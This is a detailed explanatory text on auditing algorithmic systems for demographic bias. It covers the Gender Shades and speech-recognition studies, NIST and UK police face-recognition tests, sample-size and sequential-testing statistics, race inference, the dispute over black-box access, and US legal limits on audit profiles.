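*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing test sets. In one, which the US government released in 2015, only 4.4 percent of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on them and still score well overall.

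Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and together their members had a wide range of skin colours. Three people labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. They determined each person's sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

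In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the share of each group that each product misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

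(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make the denominator everyone the product labelled female or male. Its other figures are consistent only if the denominator is the people who really belong to each group.)

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the photographs but at least 61 percent of each product's errors. IBM's overall error rate on these photographs was 12 percent. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same on the government's 2015 test set, its overall rate would have fallen to about 5 percent, only because that set had a larger share of lighter-skinned men.

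The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African photographs, which were consistent in quality and showed people of many skin types, and found the same pattern. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else, although the comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The researchers suggest that the products' training data may have lacked the facial shapes, or the ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were common among the darker-skinned people, so skin colour itself may not be the cause.

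### Did naming the companies help?

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The original three had all released updates within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall, according to a summary of the results. Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 percent, rates similar to those of the original three in 2017.

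This suggests that companies respond more to being named than to knowing about a problem in their industry. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the study can compare the named companies' improvement only with the other two's final scores. The three named companies may also have been planning updates anyway. Publicity is still a likely cause, because they updated their systems quickly and made large gains for the demographic group that had fared worst, but five companies are too few to show how often publicity works.

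Using the same photographs made the before-and-after comparison fair, but it also meant that the companies could have improved more on official portraits of politicians than on other pictures.

### Five speech recognisers

For speech, the right answer is a careful human transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the human transcript

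If a program gets one word wrong, leaves one out and adds one in a ten-word sentence, its error rate is 30 percent.

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on more than 2,000 extracts from recorded interviews. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, as Inverse's *Listen to me* reported. Apple had the largest gap, with 45 percent for Black speakers and 23 percent for white speakers. The error rate was 41 percent for Black men and 30 percent for Black women. The programs got at least half the words wrong in over 20 percent of the Black speakers' extracts and under 2 percent of the white speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

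The researchers matched the speakers by age and sex, but the two sets of recordings came from different projects. The white speakers all lived in California, while the Black speakers' interviews came from a collection of regional African American speech (Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*). Region and recording quality could therefore account for part of the gap.

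Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, removed most of these differences. Their speakers all came from the Pacific Northwest and read the same words aloud, each in the phrase "write ___ today", under similar recording conditions. The table gives the word error rates. (The Yakama are a Native American people, and ChicanX is the study's term for Mexican Americans.)

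| | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Everyone read the same words, so differences in vocabulary or grammar can't explain these gaps, and pronunciation is the most likely cause. Speakers differ, for example, in whether they pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike. IBM's product did equally well for Black and white speakers, although Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems. Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change a result considerably.

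The researchers ran this study's tests in 2022, so despite its publication date it doesn't describe current products. Single words read aloud are also easier to recognize than conversation, so the smaller gap between Black and white speakers doesn't show that companies improved after 2020. More recent reviews still treat the problem as unsolved. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) calls the disparities substantial and systematic, and cites a study in which women who spoke minority dialects fared worst, the opposite of the 2020 result for Black speakers. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) notes that African American English varies by region, age and sex, so a single error rate for Black speakers can hide large differences among them.

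### The US government's face-recognition tests

Gender Shades tested programs that classify faces, whereas face recognition programs identify people. A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold that the user sets. It can compare one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, or search a database for a face.

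The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests both uses. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs the companies never see. After Gender Shades, NIST began to publish results by group. Its 2019 report used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people (NIST). The main result, quoted in Explore AI Ethics (2019), was that in many but not all algorithms, false match rates differed between groups much more than missed match rates.

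Missed matches and false matches have different causes, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. Missed matches depend strongly on photography. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and a badly adjusted camera can catch a very tall person at the wrong angle. False matches occur even with excellent portraits, because an algorithm may score two different people from one group as more similar than two different people from another. This can happen when its training data includes too few faces from the first group. Some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates for Chinese faces, which fits that explanation.

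Face recognition has become far more accurate. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist, shows that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. But for most of the algorithms that companies submit to NIST, the false-match rate still varies by demographic group. In one of Grother's examples, a search for an East Asian woman who was not in the database returned another East Asian woman 1 time in 16, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for the equivalent error among East European men. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persisted in the September 2026 results for comparing pairs of photographs.

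Whether such a gap has narrowed depends on how it is measured. Suppose an old algorithm falsely matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of people in one group and 1 in 10,000 in another, and its replacement falsely matches 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The ratio between the groups has grown from 10 to 100, yet both groups are falsely matched less often and the absolute difference is about a ninth of what it was. NIST publishes several measures for this reason. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that better algorithms have reduced errors for people in general, at least in good photographs, but have not made false matches equally rare for all groups. Progress is clearer in programs that estimate age. Differences between groups have fallen among the newer programs that companies sent to NIST, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

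Searching a large database multiplies the chance of a false match:

expected false matches per search = false-match rate × number of people in the database

Grother gives the example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false-match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second, and nobody matches across groups. If a user searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, the searches produce about 200 false matches for the first group and 8 for the second. Adding more people from the first group to the database would widen the gap even if the algorithm stayed the same. An audit of the algorithm alone therefore can't predict how many people from each group will face a false match.

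### A system that British police used

A British test shows that much also depends on the threshold and on when users install updates. Police there use a program from Cognitec to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned, tested the version in use on 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras. The testers mixed the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity.

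| Group | Threshold 0.8: false match when the person is not in the database | Threshold 0.9: correct match when the person is in the database |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men, so the average for Black people does not reflect the rate for either group. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the test used several photographs of each. At 0.9, the program made no false matches for any group but missed more correct matches.

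Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had previously told it about the bias.

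Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the Home Office's program dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. A version that does better in NIST's tests doesn't help anyone until the user installs it. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

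London's Metropolitan Police recorded too few false alerts from live cameras in 2024–25 to compare groups reliably, though the overall figures look more reassuring than test-set results. Of 2,077 alerts, ten were false. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 percent, which is the ten false alerts divided by more than 3 million faces. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 0.5 percent.

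### From the test to the street

Vendors use these results to sell their products, although NIST doesn't treat its tests as certification. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), for example, advertises a "top tier" position for fairness in NIST's search test. NIST keeps its photographs secret so a company can't memorize them, but it can still concentrate on the kinds of picture and the measures that NIST uses.

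Pictures taken in actual use are often worse than the test images. NIST measures differences in false matches on high-quality portraits, and the British volunteers' photographs were generally good. Grother warns that very low-resolution images can cause false matches. A vendor's test result may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a blurred still from a shop's security camera. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and regulators found more false alerts in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

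The labels are coarse too. Dividing skin types into two categories groups very different complexions together, and a test that sorts everyone into male and female can't measure how a product treats transgender or non-binary people. Region of birth, which NIST uses, is only a rough substitute for ethnicity, since people born in one country can have ancestors from many others.

Even an algorithm that makes equally few mistakes for every group can lead to a wrongful arrest. Police often ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces, with no minimum similarity score. If the suspect isn't in the database, every face on that list belongs to the wrong person, and someone has to notice this. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking,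 although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes arrests in which officers treated a possible match as enough evidence instead of as a lead to investigate.

Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use however accurate it is. Error rates can't settle whether police should be able to identify people this way at all.

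## What queries alone can establish

An auditor with black-box access sees only a sample of an algorithm's outputs. The auditor has to decide in advance how many to collect, and later consider whether a gap between groups could come from chance, wrong guesses about people's race, or changes to the system during the test. Some questions, such as what caused a gap, may require another kind of access, no matter how many queries the auditor runs.

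### How many people an audit needs

A sample is large enough if it would probably reveal any gap that the auditor cares about. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for this. For two groups of equal size with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, it becomes:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

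The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the audit 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance.

Suppose a system selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. The bracket comes to 0.49 and the squared gap to 0.01, so the auditor needs about 385 people per group. If the rates are 5 and 4 percent, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,700, because the squared gap is a hundred times smaller while the bracket is only about six times smaller. A very selective employer is therefore much harder to audit than a lenient one.

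With those 385 people per group, an auditor can show that a gap exists, but not that the system fails the four-fifths rule. The true ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, so about half of all samples would fall below the threshold, whatever their size. To show that a gap exceeds a permitted tolerance, the auditor has to calculate the sample size by dividing by the square of the excess over that tolerance instead of the square of the gap. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a 10-point gap requires about 1,540 people per group.

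Estimating error rates takes more data than estimating selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only part of the sample. If 60 percent of borrowers in a group repay, a lender's auditor needs about 640 borrowers from that group to get 385 who repaid. Singh and colleagues tried their formula on a model that predicts income from US census data. Testing for a gap in true positive rates (the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies) took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in selection rates.

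Unbalanced samples also need to be larger. If only a tenth of the sample belongs to the group with the 40 percent selection rate, the auditor needs about 2,100 people in total instead of 770.

A sample too small to reveal a gap will also make the system look fair. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that a significance test can reject the starting presumption but can't confirm it. An auditor who presumes that a system is fair and finds nothing significant has not shown that it is fair. To show that, the auditor must presume the opposite, for example that the gap is at least 5 points, and collect enough evidence to reject it. If the system actually selects half of each group, this takes about 1,700 people per group at the same power and significance level.

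The auditor's presumption also affects a company's incentive to share data. If the auditor presumes fairness, the company gains by handing over as little data as possible, whereas presuming a gap gives the company a reason to supply enough data to disprove it.

### What pairing saves

A paired test needs fewer queries, because pairs in which both versions get the same answer add very little noise to the comparison. If *D* is the share of pairs with different answers and *d* is the gap between the groups, then:

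pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs of CVs, the answers differed in 8 percent of pairs and the gap was 2 percentage points. Detecting a gap like that with 80 percent power takes about 1,560 pairs, or 3,120 queries. With 1,000 pairs, the auditor had only about a 60 percent chance of finding it. Without pairing, the auditor would need two separate sets of about 9,560 CVs each, or about 19,100 queries. Pairing cuts the number of queries to about a sixth because the program usually gives both versions of a CV the same answer. It would save no queries if the two answers in a pair were no more alike than the answers to unrelated CVs.

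### Testing many groups

An auditor who divides people by two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands has 24 subgroups to test. If the system treats them all alike and the tests are independent, there is still a 71 percent chance that at least one will show a significant gap at the 5 percent level.

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 24 tests, each result needs a *p*-value below about 0.002, and a comparison that needed 385 people per group now needs about 750. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which the pymetrics researchers used, is less strict.

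In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) combine that method with a test that doesn't assume the data follow a particular distribution. On the COMPAS data, they found that the score marked Black men under 25 as likely reoffenders significantly more often than average, and white women less often. Their method also issues a "certificate of fairness" when it finds no significant difference. This is the mistake Cen and Alur warn about, since a model could receive the certificate just because the auditor tested too few people.

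### Stopping early

Auditors who pay for every query would like to stop as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary significance test doesn't allow this. An auditor who checks the *p*-value at five evenly spaced points and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) explains that unlimited checking is certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

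Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) compares two explanations after every answer: the best-fitting one with a gap of at most 5 percentage points, and the best-fitting one with a larger gap. If the larger gap makes the answers at least 16 times as likely, the auditor stops and reports a violation. If it makes them only about a fifth as likely, the auditor stops and reports compliance. Otherwise the auditor sends another query, up to a limit of 4,000.

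The researchers tested pairs of models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. All the models in this table broke the 5-point limit. Each result comes from 20 runs.

| Measure and data | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts using the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Adult census dataset | 17 points | 191 and 215 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
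| Selection rate, California survey | 9 points | 2,349 and 2,412 | 75% and 70% | 100% and 95% |
| True positive rate, Adult census dataset | 8 points | 2,751 and 2,492 | 20% and 30% | 100% and 100% |

The sequential test never reached a wrong verdict on these models, but it sometimes ran out of queries before reaching one. It saved the most queries when the gap was large. When the gap was close to the limit, where a regulator would most need an answer, it saved the fewest or gave no answer.

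The reduction from 4,000 queries to about 200 also depends on a comparison that favors the sequential test. An auditor who expected a 17-point gap and planned an ordinary test with equal numbers of men and women would need no more than about 530 queries. The sequential test's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the size of the gap beforehand. Its stopping thresholds are approximate, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't promise an exact limit on errors.

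### Choosing the next query

Zhou and colleagues go further and let the auditor choose each test case after seeing the earlier results. They treat the audit as a series of bets against the system. Suppose a vendor says that its program is right at least 90 percent of the time for every sizeable group. The auditor picks a group that might be an exception and starts with a stake of $1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 4, and each right answer multiplies it by two thirds. If the program really is right 90 percent of the time, the stake doesn't grow on average:

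0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1

Such a stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20, no matter when the auditor stops or how they pick the cases, so reaching $20 is good evidence against the vendor. Three wrong answers and two right ones would be enough, since 4³ × (2/3)² is about 28. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

An audit that searches for failures can reveal that some group gets poor results, but because of that search it can't estimate an average gap. Passing the audit is also weak evidence that no group gets poor results if the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a failing group if one exists.

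An auditor who wants to measure a gap between groups can choose queries that narrow the range of possible gaps. Hartmann and colleagues train two small models that both imitate the answers received so far. One model has the largest gap those answers allow, and the other has the smallest. The auditor then submits the texts on which the two models disagree most.

Researchers measured how much better a system ranks texts from one group than from another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the queries needed to bring the average error down to 0.02. For a comment filter that they had deliberately biased, their method took 144 queries, instead of the 5,956 needed when sampling evenly from each group. For GPT-4.1-mini's guesses about people's professions, it took 340 instead of 1,748. When they accepted an error of 0.05, their method reduced the number of queries for GPT-4.1-mini only from 212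 to 148.

These figures are less useful to a working auditor than they look. GPT-4.1-mini's true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that is off by 0.02 could miss a gap. The researchers also knew the true gaps and could see when the error was small enough, whereas an auditor has to rely on the range between the two models. The method also needs the right answer and group membership for every text in advance, which may cost more to collect than the queries.

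### Pooling small samples

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the people the system judges. A single hospital, employer or charity may have only a small and unusual set of records. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) split a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors, who each estimated the gap between how often a language model marked comments about two groups as toxic. The middle 90 percent of their estimates spanned 14 percentage points when the auditors had similar mixes of comments, but 181 points out of a possible 200 when the mixes differed greatly. Many auditors in the latter case got the direction of the gap wrong.

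Averaging those estimates doesn't help much, because an auditor with three comments about one group then counts as much as an auditor with 3,000. Biswas and colleagues instead have the auditors exchange how many queries each sent for each group and how many of those the model flagged. Adding up these counts gives exactly the result that one auditor with all the comments would get, and nobody has to share private records.

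The auditors have to trust each other's counts. As a safeguard, Biswas and colleagues collect the counts in rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose counts are inconsistent with their earlier ones. In tests with dishonest participants, this reduced the error by up to 78 percent on average. It worked least well for models that were nearly fair, because a small error can change whether they are judged fair.

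### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the usual American method of estimating race from surnames and addresses, combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of people in each small area.

Suppose 60 percent of people nationwide with a certain surname are white and 40 percent are Black. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 100,000 of the country's white people and four in 100,000 of its Black people. The auditor multiplies each surname figure by the matching neighbourhood figure, which gives 0.6 × 1 for white and 0.4 × 4 for Black. The probability that the person is Black is then 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73 percent. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

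The auditor can then label each person with the most probable race. As with advertisements, random errors in these labels make a gap look smaller. Take two groups of equal size with selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, and suppose that 20 percent of each group gets the wrong label:

measured rate, first group = 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48%

measured rate, second group = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50% = 42%

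A true gap of 10 points appears as 6. Detecting a 6-point gap takes about 1,075 people per group instead of 385.

The measured gap shrinks more when one group is small. If the group with the 40 percent rate makes up a tenth of the sample and the error rate is still 20 percent, most people labeled as members of that group belong to the other one. The 10-point gap then appears as 2.8 points.

Random errors in labeling applicants' race are fairly harmless if an auditor finds a gap, since the true gap is probably larger. Errors related to the outcome can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose a system selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants. The auditor's method labels 20 Black applicants as white because they live in richer, mostly white areas, and 16 of them were selected. It also labels 20 white applicants as Black because they live in poorer, mostly Black areas,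 and four of them were selected. The audit would then report selection rates of 38% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants, though the true rates are equal.

| | Applicants | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black: 80 Black, 20 white | 100 | 34 + 4 = 38 |
| Labelled white: 80 white, 20 Black | 100 | 46 + 16 = 62 |

The auditor would report a gap of 24 points, although the true rates are equal. The opposite pattern of errors could hide a real gap. The danger is greatest when the algorithm uses a person's address, because the address then influences both the decision and the racial label.

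When auditors infer people's race, labelling errors can distort the measured disparity if they are related to the decisions. A larger sample only makes the wrong figure more precise. To check whether the errors and decisions are related, the auditor needs a subset of people whose race is known. New York City's rules avoid the problem by excluding inferred race from hiring audits, as Cen and Alur note, but auditors must then leave out everyone whose race the employer didn't record.

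### Systems that don't give the same answer twice

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same CV can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. This makes small gaps harder to find and takes away much of the benefit of pairing. If the program in the paired example also reversed its usual answer at random one time in ten, the share of pairs with different answers would rise from 8 to 23 percent and the gap would shrink from 2 to 1.6 points. The auditor would then need about 7,100 pairs instead of 1,560.

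An auditor can measure this randomness by submitting some identical applications twice, as the Italian insurance researchers did with their quotes. But if the auditor has plenty of different CVs, testing a new pair normally provides more information than repeating an old one, because it also shows how the system treats a different kind of applicant.

Companies also change their systems during an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. An auditor who tests one group in March and the other in April could mistake an update for discrimination. Submitting both versions of an application close together, in random order, prevents this mistake. Sending the same small set of queries every day can show when the system changed.

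Regular audits raise the problem of multiple tests again. A fair system given twelve independent monthly tests at the 5 percent level has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one. Cen and Alur add that reusing the same data for later audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

### Keeping an audit honest

A company that can recognise an audit could treat the test queries differently from those of real people. One safeguard is to make the test look like ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran did this, but had to give up exact pairs within each request.

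An auditor can also include check queries, for which they already know the answers ordinary users get. If 5 percent of the answers in an audit differed from those given in real use, 50 checks would expose at least one difference about 92 percent of the time, provided the checks looked like the other queries. The auditor must first collect the ordinary answers, which requires a public version of the system or help from its users.

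Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard for regulators. The regulator gives the company a much larger set of profiles than the audit needs, and the company must run its system on all of them and commit to the answers. The regulator then looks up the answers for a secret selection of the profiles. It does this with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. A version of the technique also lets the regulator verify that the company hasn't changed its answers since committing to them.

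The scheme doesn't require the company to alter its model or reveal how it works, and it takes only a modest amount of computing. But the company has to process many extra profiles, and somebody has to assemble a large, realistic set of them. The scheme works only for an auditor with the power to impose it, so it can't help a journalist or a university researcher.

In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) design an audit that works even when some answers are unreliable, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. It needs more queries as reliability falls. They also try to address companies' reasonable objection that an outsider with enough answers can build a copy of the model. Their auditor learns only how the model compares people from different groups, and many models remain consistent with what the auditor has seen.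 They find that confidentiality and reliable auditing still conflict, because answers that reveal less about the model also give the auditor less to check.

### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond queries. White-box access lets them examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, including training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

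"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (Casper et al., 2024) gives several reasons why queries are not enough. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a problem comes from the model or from a filter placed before or after it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. When auditors do find a problem, queries tell them little about how to correct it.

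Much of the evidence that queries alone are not enough for an audit concerns rare failures, such as an unusual prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules. Queries are poor at finding those. They are much better at measuring an average gap between groups of ordinary applicants, because a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand is enough to estimate the gap with a known margin of error.

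Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum. They compare it with crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs without taking it apart. Examining the training data and methods can't replace such a test, because developers can build many models from the same data with the same method, and those models may treat groups differently. Black-box tests also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on competing products and repeat it after each update.

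In an earlier version of their paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur replied directly to Casper and colleagues that black-box access is enough to test for many properties of interest. They accept, however, that it can't reveal a developer's intentions, show whether the developer followed good practice, or explain a decision to the person it harmed. They are too confident when they write that the results of such tests are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the company answers an auditor as it answers everyone else, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

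The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access whenever the stakes call for closer scrutiny. Cen and Alur would start from queries and add only what a particular test requires. What an auditor should ask for depends on the question:

| What the auditor has | Is there a gap? | What causes it? | Is there a fairer model? |
|---|---|---|---|
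| Answers to chosen queries | Yes, for selection rates, and for error rates if the right answers are known | Shows whether a given input changes the result | Only if another available product does as well with a smaller gap |
| Numerical scores as well as decisions | Yes, sometimes with fewer queries | Little more than decisions alone | Little more than decisions alone |
| Weights and internal calculations | Yes | Can show which internal features affect the decision | Provides a starting point for retraining |
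| Training data, objective and documentation, without the model | No, only warning signs | Often, if the cause is a choice the developer made | Helps the auditor train alternatives |

Seeing the raw score behind each decision helped Pitsiorlas and colleagues in some tests but not in others. For one of the California models, it reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708, but they were then measuring a gap in average scores rather than a gap in decisions. When they compared true positive rates on the same data, most audits using raw scores reached no conclusion, although audits using only decisions usually did.

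One fact about how an algorithm was built can explain a disparity in its results. Obermeyer and colleagues found the cause of the racial gap in the hospital score without seeing the model's weights, because they knew what the vendor had trained it to predict.

Cen and Alur describe a similar case at Facebook. Around 2017, its system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Its data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An outsider who had seen the ranking objective could have questioned the weighting years earlier.

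Companies object that deeper access would expose their models and data. Casper and colleagues respond by pointing to practices in other industries. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as they bind financial auditors. Each arrangement costs money, and building interfaces that are both secure and flexible enough for this work is still a research problem.

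### Searching for a fairer model

An auditor who has found a gap can then ask whether the company could have avoided it without making the system perform worse. The answer can matter in a US discrimination claim. Auditors can sometimes find it by querying rival products that do the same task. In Buolamwini and Gebru's test, Microsoft's product was more accurate than IBM's for all four groups and had a smaller gap between the groups it served best and worst, so a buyer of IBM's product could have had a fairer and more accurate one.

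Most systems have no such obvious alternative, because each employer or lender trains a model on its own data. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a fairer version still exists in nearly all cases. Developers can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, and some will disadvantage a protected group less. On this view, companies should make a reasonable effort to find a less discriminatory model before they use an algorithm with a disparate impact.

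Success is harder to define. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, find that formal definitions of such an algorithm are unreliable without separate data on which to compare models. Someone who tries thousands of models on the same people will find a few that look fair and accurate by luck but do worse on the next applicants. They conclude that no purely numerical definition will work and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for a less discriminatory algorithm, but consider these limits weak.

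Training a model as good as the company's may also cost more than any claimant can afford. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) try to show that a fairer model exists without building it. They imagine a graph with the gap in selection rates along the bottom and the model's prediction error up the side. A curve marks the smallest error that any model of a given size can achieve at each gap. If the company's model lies well above the curve, some other model could have a smaller gap with no more error.

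Finding that curve normally means training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for its shape that also accounts for model size and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, uses them to fit the formula, and calculates where the curve would lie for a model as large as the company's. The formula gives an upper limit for the curve, so if its assumptions hold and the company's model lies above that limit, a better alternative exists.

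The claimant doesn't need the company's model for this, but besides queries does need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The researchers have tried the method only on synthetic data. The method also measures performance by a standard statistical error, which an employer could argue misses what makes someone good at the job.

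## What auditors may do and which audits the law requires

An auditor who invents job applicants usually has to break a website's rules, because most sites forbid false profiles and automated queries. In the United States, researchers feared for years that this could be a crime as well as a breach of contract. Court decisions in 2020 and 2021 removed most of the criminal risk, but companies can still sue auditors or close their accounts. The European Union gives some researchers a right to platforms' data, while New York City requires employers to commission audits.

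### When a false profile could be a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. If a website's terms of service determine who is authorized, anyone who breaks them may be committing a crime, including an auditor who gives a false name.

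In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who had helped to classify audit designs two years earlier, challenged the law with three other researchers and a journalism organization. By 2018 the court had dismissed everything except one free-speech claim by two of the researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists who later audited pymetrics. They planned to post invented job-seeker profiles and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster, and check whether race, sex or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They would label each profile and vacancy as fake to avoid wasting anyone's time. The head of the Justice Department's computer crime section didn't expect anyone to prosecute such work, but testified that a prosecution wasn't impossible.

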